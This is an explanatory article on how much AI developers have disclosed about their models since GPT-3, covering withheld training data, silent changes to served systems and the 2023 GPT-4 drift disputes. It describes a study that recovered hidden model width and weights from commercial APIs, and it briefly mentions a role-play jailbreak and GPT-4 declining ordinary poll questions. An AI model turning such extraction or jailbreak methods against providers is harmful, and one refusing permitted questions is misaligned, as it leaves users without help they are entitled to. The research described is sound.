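# What AI developers have kept secret about their models since GPT-3, and what it has done to trust in them

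## What there is to disclose about a model, with GPT-3 as the example

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. A developer builds one by running a huge amount of text through a network of adjustable numbers and correcting the numbers until the predictions improve. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let people use such a model through a web page or an app. People outside the company cannot see how it built the model, or exactly what runs when they type a question. They depend on what the developer publishes, what outsiders can work out by testing and, occasionally, what court cases reveal.

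Leading AI developers used to disclose a good deal about their models. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020, it published a long paper containing much of what another laboratory would need to build something similar. Its report on GPT-4, three years later, left out most of the equivalent facts, and other leading companies also disclose less than they did. The models have also become live services, which their providers often change in ways that users cannot see. This section uses GPT-3 to introduce the vocabulary because OpenAI disclosed so much about it, and because one of the things OpenAI left out later became an issue in court.

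### What OpenAI published

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3 as a model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose learned values are called the model's weights. The parameters sit in 96 layers, which are blocks of calculation that the text passes through one after another. Before the text enters the first layer, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3 could handle 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 English words. Inside the network, each token becomes a list of 12,288 numbers that every layer revises.

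These figures are consistent with each other. In a network of this design, each layer has about 12 × width² parameters, where the width is the length of that list, so 96 layers have about 12 × 96 × 12,288², or 173.9 billion. Most of the remaining parameters are in the grid that turns tokens into numbers.

For the training data, the paper has a recipe with amounts. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens from five sources:

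| Source | Share of training | Tokens available | Passes through the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, after filtering | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, and WebText2 consists of pages OpenAI collected by scraping links. Common Crawl made up 82% of the available text but 60% of the text used in training, because OpenAI drew more often on sources it thought were better. OpenAI trained the model on the Wikipedia text more than three times over, and left more than half of the filtered Common Crawl text unused. (The training shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

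The appendix includes the line of code that decided which Common Crawl pages to keep. A classifier scored each page for its resemblance to curated text, and a random draw based on that score determined whether the page stayed. Readers can calculate from the published formula that a page with a score of zero had a 1 in 512 chance of being kept.

The figures in the table are mostly consistent. Common Crawl's 60% share of 300 billion training tokens is 180 billion, or 0.44 passes through its 410 billion tokens, which matches the table. WebText2's 22% share is 66 billion tokens, or about 3.5 passes through its 19 billion, but the table lists 2.9, and rounding is too small to explain the gap. This is probably a minor error, but readers can find it only because the paper includes the numbers.

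Then there is training compute, the amount of arithmetic that the training took, which is a rough guide to what a model cost. The usual estimate is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training also works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which triples the total from two operations to six. For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10²³ because they use the unrounded 174.6 billion parameters. They also give the total as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion per second.

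The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Brown and colleagues calculated their figure with the same formula rather than measuring it on the machines. It shows only that the paper is consistent with itself. The formula is still useful to outsiders, who can estimate a model's size, its number of training tokens or its training compute if they know the other two. A company that wants to hide a model's size therefore also has to withhold the number of training tokens or the compute.

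Brown and colleagues also admitted in the paper that a bug had left some text in GPT-3's training data that overlapped with the tests used to grade it. They had tried to remove all such text, since a model can score too well on questions that were in its training data, but the filter missed some of it, notably in long documents such as books. Retraining would have cost too much, so they measured the overlap test by test, dropped some results and put an asterisk on others, which let readers discount the scores for themselves.

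### What OpenAI left out

Two of the five sources, Books1 and Books2, have names that meant nothing outside OpenAI. Together they supplied about 16% of the training, but Brown and colleagues describe them only as "internet-based books corpora", without listing titles or saying where the books came from. Other developers were more specific at the time. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), about a larger model from Microsoft and Nvidia, has a similar table, but most of its rows are named parts of the Pile, a public dataset that outsiders could examine.

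Litigation revealed where OpenAI got its book collections. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that, according to a magistrate judge's order, an OpenAI employee downloaded them in 2018 from Library Genesis, a pirate library, and the company deleted them in mid-2022. So the vaguest entries in the table were also the ones with serious legal risk, though that does not prove OpenAI was vague for that reason.

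OpenAI also withheld the weights. The survey *Multilingual Large Language Models and Curse of Multilinguality* (2024) notes that outside researchers have no open access to GPT-3 for further training. Without the weights, nobody else could run a copy of the model, look inside it, or confirm that OpenAI's paid service was running the model described in the paper. A model whose weights anyone can download and run is called an open-weight model.

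OpenAI did release the tokenizer, and its vocabulary gives clues about the text it was built from, because a tokenizer of this type is made by counting which sequences of characters are most common in a body of text. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used such clues to estimate that the text behind GPT-3's tokenizer, which OpenAI had reused from GPT-2, was 99.1% English, and that the text behind GPT-3.5's was 62.6% computer code. These estimates describe the text used to build the tokenizers, which may have a different mix from the text used to train the models.

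*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, a 2025 newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists GPT-5's architecture, training methods and training data as undisclosed. Those three subjects make up nearly everything in the GPT-3 paper apart from the test results.

### The model and the served system

Even a complete paper on GPT-3 would have described only the model. Someone who sends a question to ChatGPT or Claude gets an answer from a served system, which consists of the weights and everything else that shapes the reply. A provider can change most of that system without retraining anything.

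A customer can request a model by the name of a snapshot or by an alias. A snapshot is a fixed version of the model, often with a date in its name, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. An alias is a general name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot, such as claude-sonnet-4-5 for the same model. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has dropped the dates since its 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but is a fixed snapshot, as Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains. OpenAI has an alias called chat-latest, which points to the model currently used in ChatGPT. The company repointed it on October 7 and again on November 24, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

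The number format is the precision at which the provider stores each weight. Storing weights at lower precision, called quantization, makes a model cheaper to run but sometimes reduces its quality. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, which would fill about 234 gigabytes at 16 bits each. In the format OpenAI ships, with most of the weights at about 4 bits, it takes up about 63 gigabytes, according to *RealFin* (2026), a study of how models reason about finance. OpenAI chose and disclosed that format. A customer has more reason to worry when a hosting company compresses a model further without saying so.

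Reasoning effort is a setting for how much intermediate text a model produces before it answers. It can matter as much as the choice of model. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, using the same weights each time. More effort usually helps, but the smaller gpt-oss-20b did worse at high effort than at medium on a test of airline customer service (38.0% against 42.6%).

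The system prompt is text that the provider puts ahead of the user's message, usually without showing it to the user. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that set word limits on what the model wrote. One of its later tests showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company removed the instruction after four days. The system prompt is part of the harness, the software around a model in a product, which also includes its memory and tools. A provider can make a new product by changing the harness and keeping the same weights. In November 2026 OpenAI began offering some existing models with a harness for clinical questions, which runs web searches against a separate index of medical sources.

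OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router, which is software that selects which of the two answers a request. The choice depends on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and phrases such as "think hard about this". Smaller versions take over when a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI published all this at the launch, but Fortune (2025) reported that many users still assumed GPT-5 was a single model.

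A fallback sends a flagged request to another, usually weaker, model. The flag comes from a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous uses. For instance, when the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 flags a request, Anthropic sends it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, each response includes the name of the model that produced it, so software developers can see the switch.

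Asking for a snapshot by name therefore does not fix everything that affects the model's behavior. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model name will stay the same, but warns that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the software that picks each next token from the model's predictions) can change, with "minor differences in observable behavior". Faults in a service can have larger effects. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

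The clearest example of the same weights giving worse answers comes from August 2025. Many companies host gpt-oss-120b because it is open-weight. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the 2025 AIME 32 times against each host, with the reasoning effort set to high. Simon Willison's *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (2025) reports that six hosts scored 93.3%, while Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0%, which is four more wrong answers on a 30-question exam. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft explained that Azure had been running an old version of its serving software, which ignored the effort setting and treated every request as medium. His explanation fits OpenAI's own figure for medium effort, which is also 80.0%. After Microsoft updated the software, Azure's score rose to 93.3%.

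Azure gave its customers the model they had asked for, but not at the high effort they had requested. Another host scored far lower, at 36.7%, but it openly sells compressed versions of models. Amazon scored 83.3% in the first round and 80.0% in an updated one, and its results were still unexplained when Willison wrote.

Outsiders could work this out because they had several hosts to compare and a published score for each effort level. Nobody can make that comparison for a model that only its developer serves. Even open weights don't guarantee that a host's service will match the developer's. The Chinese developer Moonshot reported in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026) that its tests of various hosts of its open-weight Kimi models found widespread differences from its own service. Moonshot competes with those hosts for customers, so it stands to gain from the finding, but it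 released its tests for others to run.

### Who needs to know, and what

How much of this a company should disclose depends partly on who will see it. Most researchers and journalists, like the rest of the public, can use only what the company publishes, such as a paper or a system card (a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards).

Customers who build products on a model need practical information, such as warning of a change that could break their product, more than they need a count of its layers. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI commits to emailing customers who are using a model before retiring it, normally with at least six months' notice if the model is generally available. Anthropic tells buyers how much text each current model can take in and produce, and how recent its knowledge is.

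Regulators, auditors and courts can sometimes see what a company would never publish, because they can promise confidentiality or compel an answer. In November 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to hand over its in-house lawyers' communications about the deletion of the Library Genesis data (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit*, 2025). Some newer laws also require developers to disclose some information about their training data. So a company accused of disclosing nothing may still have given auditors facts it keeps from the public.

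In public debate, people also tend to confuse three complaints about the companies themselves. Secrecy about construction means withholding how a developer built a model, such as its size, data and training. A silent change is a change to the served system that the provider does not tell users about when it takes effect. Deception means leading people to believe something the provider knows to be false, for example by charging for one model and knowingly answering with a cheaper one. An unannounced substitution like this can also happen by accident, in which case it is a fault rather than deception.

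One of these complaints can be true of a company when the others are not. OpenAI kept GPT-5's architecture secret but openly described what its router does. Anyone could download gpt-oss-120b, but Azure's customers still got less than they had asked for, apparently by accident. The complaints also need different evidence. Secrecy is visible from what a company publishes, and good testing can catch a silent change. Proving deception requires finding out what people inside the company knew, which outside tests cannot show on their own.

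## From GPT-3 to GPT-4: what was withheld and why, 2020 to 2023

OpenAI began to disclose less about its models soon after it published the GPT-3 paper. In 2020 it started selling access to GPT-3 through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to a model and get a reply. Customers could choose between four models called Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, in rising order of ability and price. The paper had described eight models of different sizes, but OpenAI did not tell customers which of the eight they were buying.

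EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that builds open language models, worked out a likely answer in 2021. It ran the four models through public tests and matched each one to the model in the GPT-3 paper with the closest scores. In one test, LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage. In another, HellaSwag, it chooses the most sensible continuation of a short description.

| Name in the API | Closest model in the GPT-3 paper | LAMBADA: API model / paper | HellaSwag: API model / paper |
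|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 350 million parameters | 51.6% / 54.3% | 43.4% / 43.6% |
| Babbage | 1.3 billion | 62.4% / 63.6% | 54.5% / 54.7% |
| Curie | 6.7 billion | 68.5% / 70.3% | 68.5% / 67.4% |
| Davinci | 175 billion | 74.8% / 76.2% | 78.1% / 78.9% |

HellaSwag scores differ clearly between model sizes. In the paper, the models just smaller and just larger than the one Babbage matched, with 760 million and 2.7 billion parameters, scored 51.0% and 62.8%. EleutherAI still called its evidence suggestive rather than ironclad, because its versions of the tests differed a little from OpenAI's and OpenAI was probably still adjusting the models.

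### How researchers misread text-davinci-002

The next gap in disclosure concerned training, and it led researchers to a wrong conclusion. In January 2022 OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default in its API. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how it trained them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People first wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked several of its answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model rated highly.

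In a footnote to the same announcement, OpenAI said that the versions customers could use were trained with a "similar but slightly different" method, which it would describe in a later publication. Many readers missed the footnote and assumed that the API's instruction-following models, including text-davinci-002, were RLHF models. They studied these models to learn what RLHF does.

One of those readers was janus, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) showed that text-davinci-002 kept giving the same few answers. Asked "are bugs real?", it replied almost identically each time, often assigning more than 99% probability to each successive token. Asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while the original Davinci spread its choices fairly evenly. In the post's first title, janus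 attributed this to RLHF.

Then janus learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* retracts the explanation but keeps the observations, and in it janus apologized for helping spread the error. OpenAI confirmed this in late 2022 on a documentation page called "Model index for researchers". According to a reader's summary posted under the update, OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers written by people and model answers that human raters had given 7 out of 7, a method it called FeedME. Only the next model, text-davinci-003, had been trained with RLHF.

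The index also made the name GPT-3.5 public, so people who had called text-davinci-002 a version of GPT-3 had the wrong generation as well. In follow-up work, researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture tested text-davinci-003 and reported in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* that the fixation on 97 had gone. Their first version used Davinci as the untrained baseline, until commenters pointed out that the newer models came from a different model, code-davinci-002.

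People still disagreed about whether RLHF narrows a model's answers. One commenter objected that text-davinci-003 wrote strikingly similar poems, and that a model can vary its individual words while always arriving at the same result. Jan Leike, an OpenAI researcher, said that the highly rated answers used in FeedME came from a mix of earlier models. If some of those were RLHF models, text-davinci-002 could have acquired their tendencies by imitation. But nobody could still treat its behavior as direct evidence about RLHF.

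Some readers went further and accused OpenAI of lying. In the discussion under *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* (SFT, supervised fine-tuning, is training by imitation), one participant replied that OpenAI had not explicitly lied, but that its documentation was easy to misread and the company did little to correct the misreading. The footnote supports that reply because it disclosed that the methods differed. But "slightly different" poorly described a method that left out the reinforcement learning, and researchers waited about ten months for a better description.

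### From detailed papers to the GPT-4 report

Other laboratories were still publishing long technical papers in these years. In December 2021 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, described Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. In March 2022 it published a paper on Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Google published its paper on PaLM in April 2022. The catalog *Transformer models* (2023) lists PaLM's size (540 billion parameters), the amount of its training text (780 billion tokens), and even the size of its vocabulary (256,000 tokens) and the number of programming languages in its data (24).

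Anyone could use those figures and the formula in the previous section to estimate PaLM's training compute at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, eight times that of GPT-3. Google did not release PaLM's weights, so a company could evidently explain how it had built a model without releasing the model itself.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 with a blog post and no paper. The post said that OpenAI had started from a GPT-3.5 model and used RLHF, but it did not give the model's size or describe the data. Within two weeks, outside researchers Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) had published a long attempt to trace ChatGPT's abilities back through the GPT-3.5 models, partly to help others reproduce them.

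GPT-4 followed on March 14, 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) runs to 98 pages, including a system card. In a single sentence, OpenAI says it is giving no further details about the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method "or similar", because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

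The report does give a few facts about how GPT-4 was built. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the same general type of network as GPT-3. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token, using publicly available data and data licensed from others, and then applied RLHF. Most of the rest of the report is about performance. OpenAI listed scores on dozens of exams, checked the exams for questions the model had seen in training, and dropped one set of tests, BIG-bench, after finding that parts of it had accidentally been included in the training data.

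One experiment shows how OpenAI could report a technical result while hiding the numbers behind it. The company wanted to know whether it could predict GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, before it had finished training. It trained smaller models in a similar way, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their results:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

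Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute OpenAI used. The curve predicted GPT-4's loss accurately, and OpenAI published the graph. But OpenAI left out the constants and showed compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see that the method worked but not how much compute any of the models took.

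OpenAI also promised to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. The public record changed little in the next year. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), an item-by-item review of GPT-4 by the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models, found no public figures in May 2024 for the amount of data, the training compute, the energy used or the wages of the people who labeled data. The review found that OpenAI had disclosed some other details, including how it filtered sexual text out of the training data and who owned the hardware (Microsoft's Azure).

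### What OpenAI and its critics said

In interviews that week, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, gave competition as the main reason for the secrecy, ahead of safety. Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, reported him saying that OpenAI did not want rivals to copy its achievement quickly, and that safety would matter more as models became more capable. He told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side".

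OpenAI's founders had promised in 2015 to collaborate freely with others. Vincent asked Sutskever about the change in approach in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, and Sutskever answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He expected that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing powerful AI was unwise. He said that training data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out that the data contained pirated material.

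Several researchers objected that they could no longer check OpenAI's work. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, told Vice (*OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*) that as a scientist she found it hard to rely on results she could not verify or replicate. She also wanted to know about the human labor and carbon emissions behind the model. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thought calling the document a technical report was misleading, and he expected other companies to follow OpenAI's example.

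Two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Google wrote in its report on PaLM 2 that it was withholding "model size and architecture" from publication. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) quotes this passage. Google had published both details for the first PaLM 13 months earlier. The 2024 paper also lists Anthropic's Claude 2, released in July 2023, among the leading models whose inner workings the public knew little about. By the end of 2023, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all selling their best models without disclosing the models' size.

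### How well the reasons fit what OpenAI withheld

"Safety" can refer to the worry that someone will use published methods to build a dangerous model, or to the worry that someone will use the details to attack the existing one. Critics suspected that OpenAI also wanted to avoid lawsuits over its data, a reason it did not give. Each of these reasons explains some of the withheld facts better than others.

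| Reason | Facts it could justify withholding | Facts it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Size, compute, hardware, training method, data mixture | Data workers' wages and locations |
| Misuse by people building their own models | Training method and, less clearly, size and compute | Who owned the training text, who labeled it |
| Security of the existing model | Details of the architecture | Energy use, wages, most facts about data |
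| Legal exposure | Sources and copyright status of the data | Size, hardware, compute, training method |

Competition is the reason that applies to the most withheld information, including some facts that look harmless, such as energy use. Anyone who knows roughly how efficient the chips are can use an energy figure to estimate training compute. If they also know how much data the model was trained on, they can estimate its size.

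With Chinchilla, DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and that a smaller model trained on more text could do better for similar compute. By publishing the result, DeepMind let every competitor use it without paying for the experiments. OpenAI had reason to think its own findings would be worth as much to others.

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, replied in 2023 that others with the same resources could do what OpenAI was doing, and that the company was just protecting its place in the market. GPT-3's history partly supports him. Despite the detailed paper, it took about two years for another group, at Meta, to publish a deliberate replication, although others had built comparable models within one year. A lack of money, chips and skilled staff seems to have held competitors back more than a lack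 of information did. But Riedl's point does not refute OpenAI's, since OpenAI itself said it was protecting its place in the market. The competitive reason for secrecy also weakens with time. GPT-4's size can hardly help a competitor in late 2026, but OpenAI still has not published it.

The misuse argument is harder to assess because Sutskever moved between publishing facts about a model and releasing the model itself. When interviewers asked him why OpenAI had withheld facts about GPT-4, he answered partly by arguing against open-sourcing. Releasing a model's weights lets anyone run it and remove its safeguards, but publishing its size or data sources does not. Someone who wanted to misuse those details would still need an enormous number of chips to train a model.

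The best defense of this secrecy is that a company cannot take back what it has published, and if it waits to withhold its methods until they are clearly dangerous, it may be too late. That is a reason to be careful about publishing training methods, but it does little to justify hiding where the data came from.

Secrecy also makes it harder to keep models safe. Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI said he would not trust a self-driving car in the snow if its training had included no snowy roads, and that without knowing GPT-4's training data, nobody could say where its gaps were. William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest fixes when the model went wrong. Sutskever acknowledged that letting more people study models had merit, and said OpenAI gave some research institutions access for that purpose. Jess Whittlestone, of the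 British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but that companies should not decide such questions without independent third parties.

Sutskever's prediction that open releases would come to be seen as unwise has not come true so far. Even OpenAI, his former company, released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025.

Security is a narrower argument for secrecy. Attackers benefit from knowing how a system works, and Carlini and colleagues note that even one recovered detail might help with later attacks. But they recovered such details from the outside (see the end of this section), so the companies' silence had not protected those details. The companies responded by changing what their services returned to customers, which is a more direct defense. A hacker who broke in and copied the weights would also get the architecture.

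Schmidt found it hard to believe that competition and safety were the only reasons for the secrecy, because hiding training data also makes a company harder to sue. He pointed to the image generator Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a public dataset that artists could search for their own work. Artists were by then suing Stability AI, the company behind the generator. The GPT-3 paper supports this suspicion somewhat. In it, OpenAI published the proportions of its data mixture, which competitors could use, but not the origin of its two book collections, which court records later traced to a pirate library.

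Sutskever's answer that data is technology is still plausible, because choosing and mixing text is a large part of building a good model. Fear of lawsuits also cannot explain why OpenAI hid GPT-4's size and compute. But a company worried only about competitors could have told a regulator or an auditor in confidence whether its data included pirated books. The evidence is consistent with OpenAI having several motives, and outsiders cannot tell how much each one mattered without internal documents.

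### Leaks and estimates

With no official figures, people relied on rumor. In June 2023 the programmer George Hotz said on a podcast that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. The following month SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry, put the total at about 1.8 trillion, divided among 16 "experts". Such a model uses only a few of its experts for each token, so it costs less to run than its total size suggests.

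The two accounts agree on the total of 1.8 trillion but not on the number of parts. Their agreement is weak evidence, since both could have come from the same source. OpenAI has not confirmed either account.

Prices and speeds give another clue, because larger models usually cost more to run and produce text more slowly. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* used both to estimate that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was about an eighth of the size of GPT-4, or around 200 billion parameters. The method requires a guess at OpenAI's profit margin, and Epoch AI warned that the result could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion. The estimate also assumes that GPT-4 has about 1.6 trillion parameters, close to the leaked figures, so it would need to change if the leaks were wrong.

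### Measuring a hidden dimension

In March 2024 two groups of researchers published ways to measure a model's undisclosed width from the outputs of its API, rather than guess it. Width is the length of the model's internal list of numbers for each token.

The idea rests on the last step of the calculation. Before choosing a token, the model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. GPT-4 has about 100,000 possible tokens, so each full set of scores is a list of about 100,000 numbers. But the model computes all of them from the much shorter internal list, by multiplying it by a fixed grid of weights:

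scores = W × h

Here h is the internal list and W is the grid. Because h is short, the scores cannot vary freely. If h had only two numbers, every possible set of scores would lie on a single plane, and a researcher who had seen two sets that were different enough could build all the others by combining them. With a width of 2,048, the researcher would need 2,048 such sets. So researchers can find the width by collecting scores for many different texts and counting how many sets they need before any new one can be built from those they already have.

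Carlini and colleagues first tried this on six open models whose widths they knew. For five of them, the estimate was off by at most one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768, and they found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. Commercial APIs did not return full sets of scores, but some returned enough partial information for the researchers to reconstruct them.

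They then measured a width of 1,024 for OpenAI's Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. For less than $20, they also recovered the grid W for both models, up to a mathematical transformation that outsiders cannot undo. In the GPT-3 paper, only the models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters have those widths, so EleutherAI's estimates for these two models held up three years later.

The researchers got OpenAI's permission before extracting the grids, checked their results with the company and deleted the data afterwards. They also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then widely used through the API, but did not publish it. The other group, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), published an estimate of about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

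A model's width alone does not reveal its size or the rest of its design. In a network built like GPT-3, a width of 4,096 means about 200 million parameters per layer, so 32 layers would hold 6.4 billion and 96 layers would hold 19 billion. A mixture-of-experts model of the same width could hold many more. This method also could not reveal anything about the training data.

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the technique or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues thought providers should consider leaving this access open. The pattern in a model's scores works like a signature, which customers could use to check which model they were getting and to notice an unannounced update. Blocking access would also take away information that customers use for other legitimate purposes. The access was a real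 security problem, since it had let researchers copy part of a commercial model, but restricting it also made the companies' services harder to check.

Leading developers have not gone back to disclosing as much as the GPT-3 paper did. The reports published with closed frontier models in 2026 are mainly system cards about tests, risks and safeguards, and they do not normally give the number of parameters or layers. Developers of open-weight models cannot keep those numbers secret, because anyone who downloads the weights can work them out.

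## The first disputes over silent changes to ChatGPT, 2023

Within three months of GPT-4's release in March 2023, many regular users believed it was getting worse. On June 3, one wrote on OpenAI's developer forum that it was like driving a Ferrari for a month and then finding it had become an old pickup, Futurism's *Touching Grass* reported. VentureBeat reported that others complained of weaker logic and refused requests, and guessed that OpenAI had changed the training data or infrastructure.

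On July 13 Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product, replied on Twitter, "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber." He said that each new version was smarter than the one before, and suggested that people who used GPT-4 heavily were starting to notice faults they had missed. The Decoder reported that he also asked for examples and attributed one to a bug.

His explanation was reasonable, and Willison (2023) also thought that users were probably seeing more flaws as the novelty wore off. But impressions couldn't settle the question, because a user who remembers a good answer from April and gets a bad one in June has usually asked two different questions. To settle it, someone had to ask an old version and a new one the same questions.

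### The March and June versions compared

OpenAI's API made that possible by offering March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran the same tests on both snapshots of each model. OpenAI had announced the June snapshots on June 13 in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), giving two weeks' notice that the aliases gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo would switch to them. The study therefore measured the effects of an announced update, and could not show whether OpenAI had also changed ChatGPT without telling anyone.

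The first version of the paper, from July, tested four tasks, and two of the results caused most of the alarm. In one task, the researchers asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 821 characters to about 4, because the June version usually skipped the working and answered "No".

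The other task was programming. The researchers used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that automatically runs each program and checks its output. The share of GPT-4's programs that the site accepted fell from 52% to 10%, and GPT-3.5's share fell from 22% to 2%.

Some news outlets concluded that ChatGPT was getting stupider, but Zou told *Scientific American* that it was very hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse ("Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time").

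The final version of the paper, from October, has eight tasks and a different prime test, which now includes 500 composite numbers (numbers that are not prime) as well as 500 primes. GPT-4's results on seven of the tasks were:

| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes and composites | Correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers | Correct answers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
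| Sensitive questions | Direct answers | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion polls | Questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programming | Programs accepted as written | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Questions needing several Wikipedia searches | Exact matches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |

On the eighth, a set of visual puzzles, both models improved by about 2 percentage points.

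A lower number in this table isn't always worse, because the models were not supposed to answer the sensitive questions. GPT-4 also got better at resisting a popular jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral character. Under that jailbreak, it directly answered 78% of the sensitive questions in March but 31% in June.

The models' answers vary from one run to the next, so the researchers also measured how much two runs of the same snapshot differed. Two runs of GPT-3.5's March snapshot gave different answers to 2.8% of the opinion poll questions, and two runs of its June snapshot differed on 7.0%. Between the March and June snapshots, 27% of the answers changed, far more than chance variation would produce.

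### Capability and behavior

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, replied to the July version in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argued that the study had found changed behavior but no evidence of lost capability. A model's capability is what it can do, while its behavior is what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model gains most of its capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training. Developers then adjust its behavior by fine-tuning, which is cheap enough to repeat often and can bring out or suppress a capability.

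They had noticed that all 500 numbers in the first prime test were prime. A model that cannot test whether a number is prime, and always answers "prime", would score 100% on that test. If fine-tuning then led it to answer "not prime" every time, it would score 0%, though its ability to identify primes would not have changed. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, it would score 50% both times.

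The original test had used only primes, so Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composites. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", while GPT-3.5 did the reverse. GPT-4's long answers from March also contained little real working. For 19997, it correctly listed the primes it would have to try as divisors, then stated that none of them divided the number without showing any division.

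This accounts for most of the fall from 97.6% to 2.4%, but the results in the October version of the paper only partly fit it. If GPT-4's scores on the primes were the same in both versions, its overall accuracy of 51.1% in June means that it got about 99.8% of the composites right, which fits a model that always answers "not prime". But its overall accuracy of 84.0% in March means that it got about 70% of the composites right, and a model that always guessed "prime" would have gotten none right.

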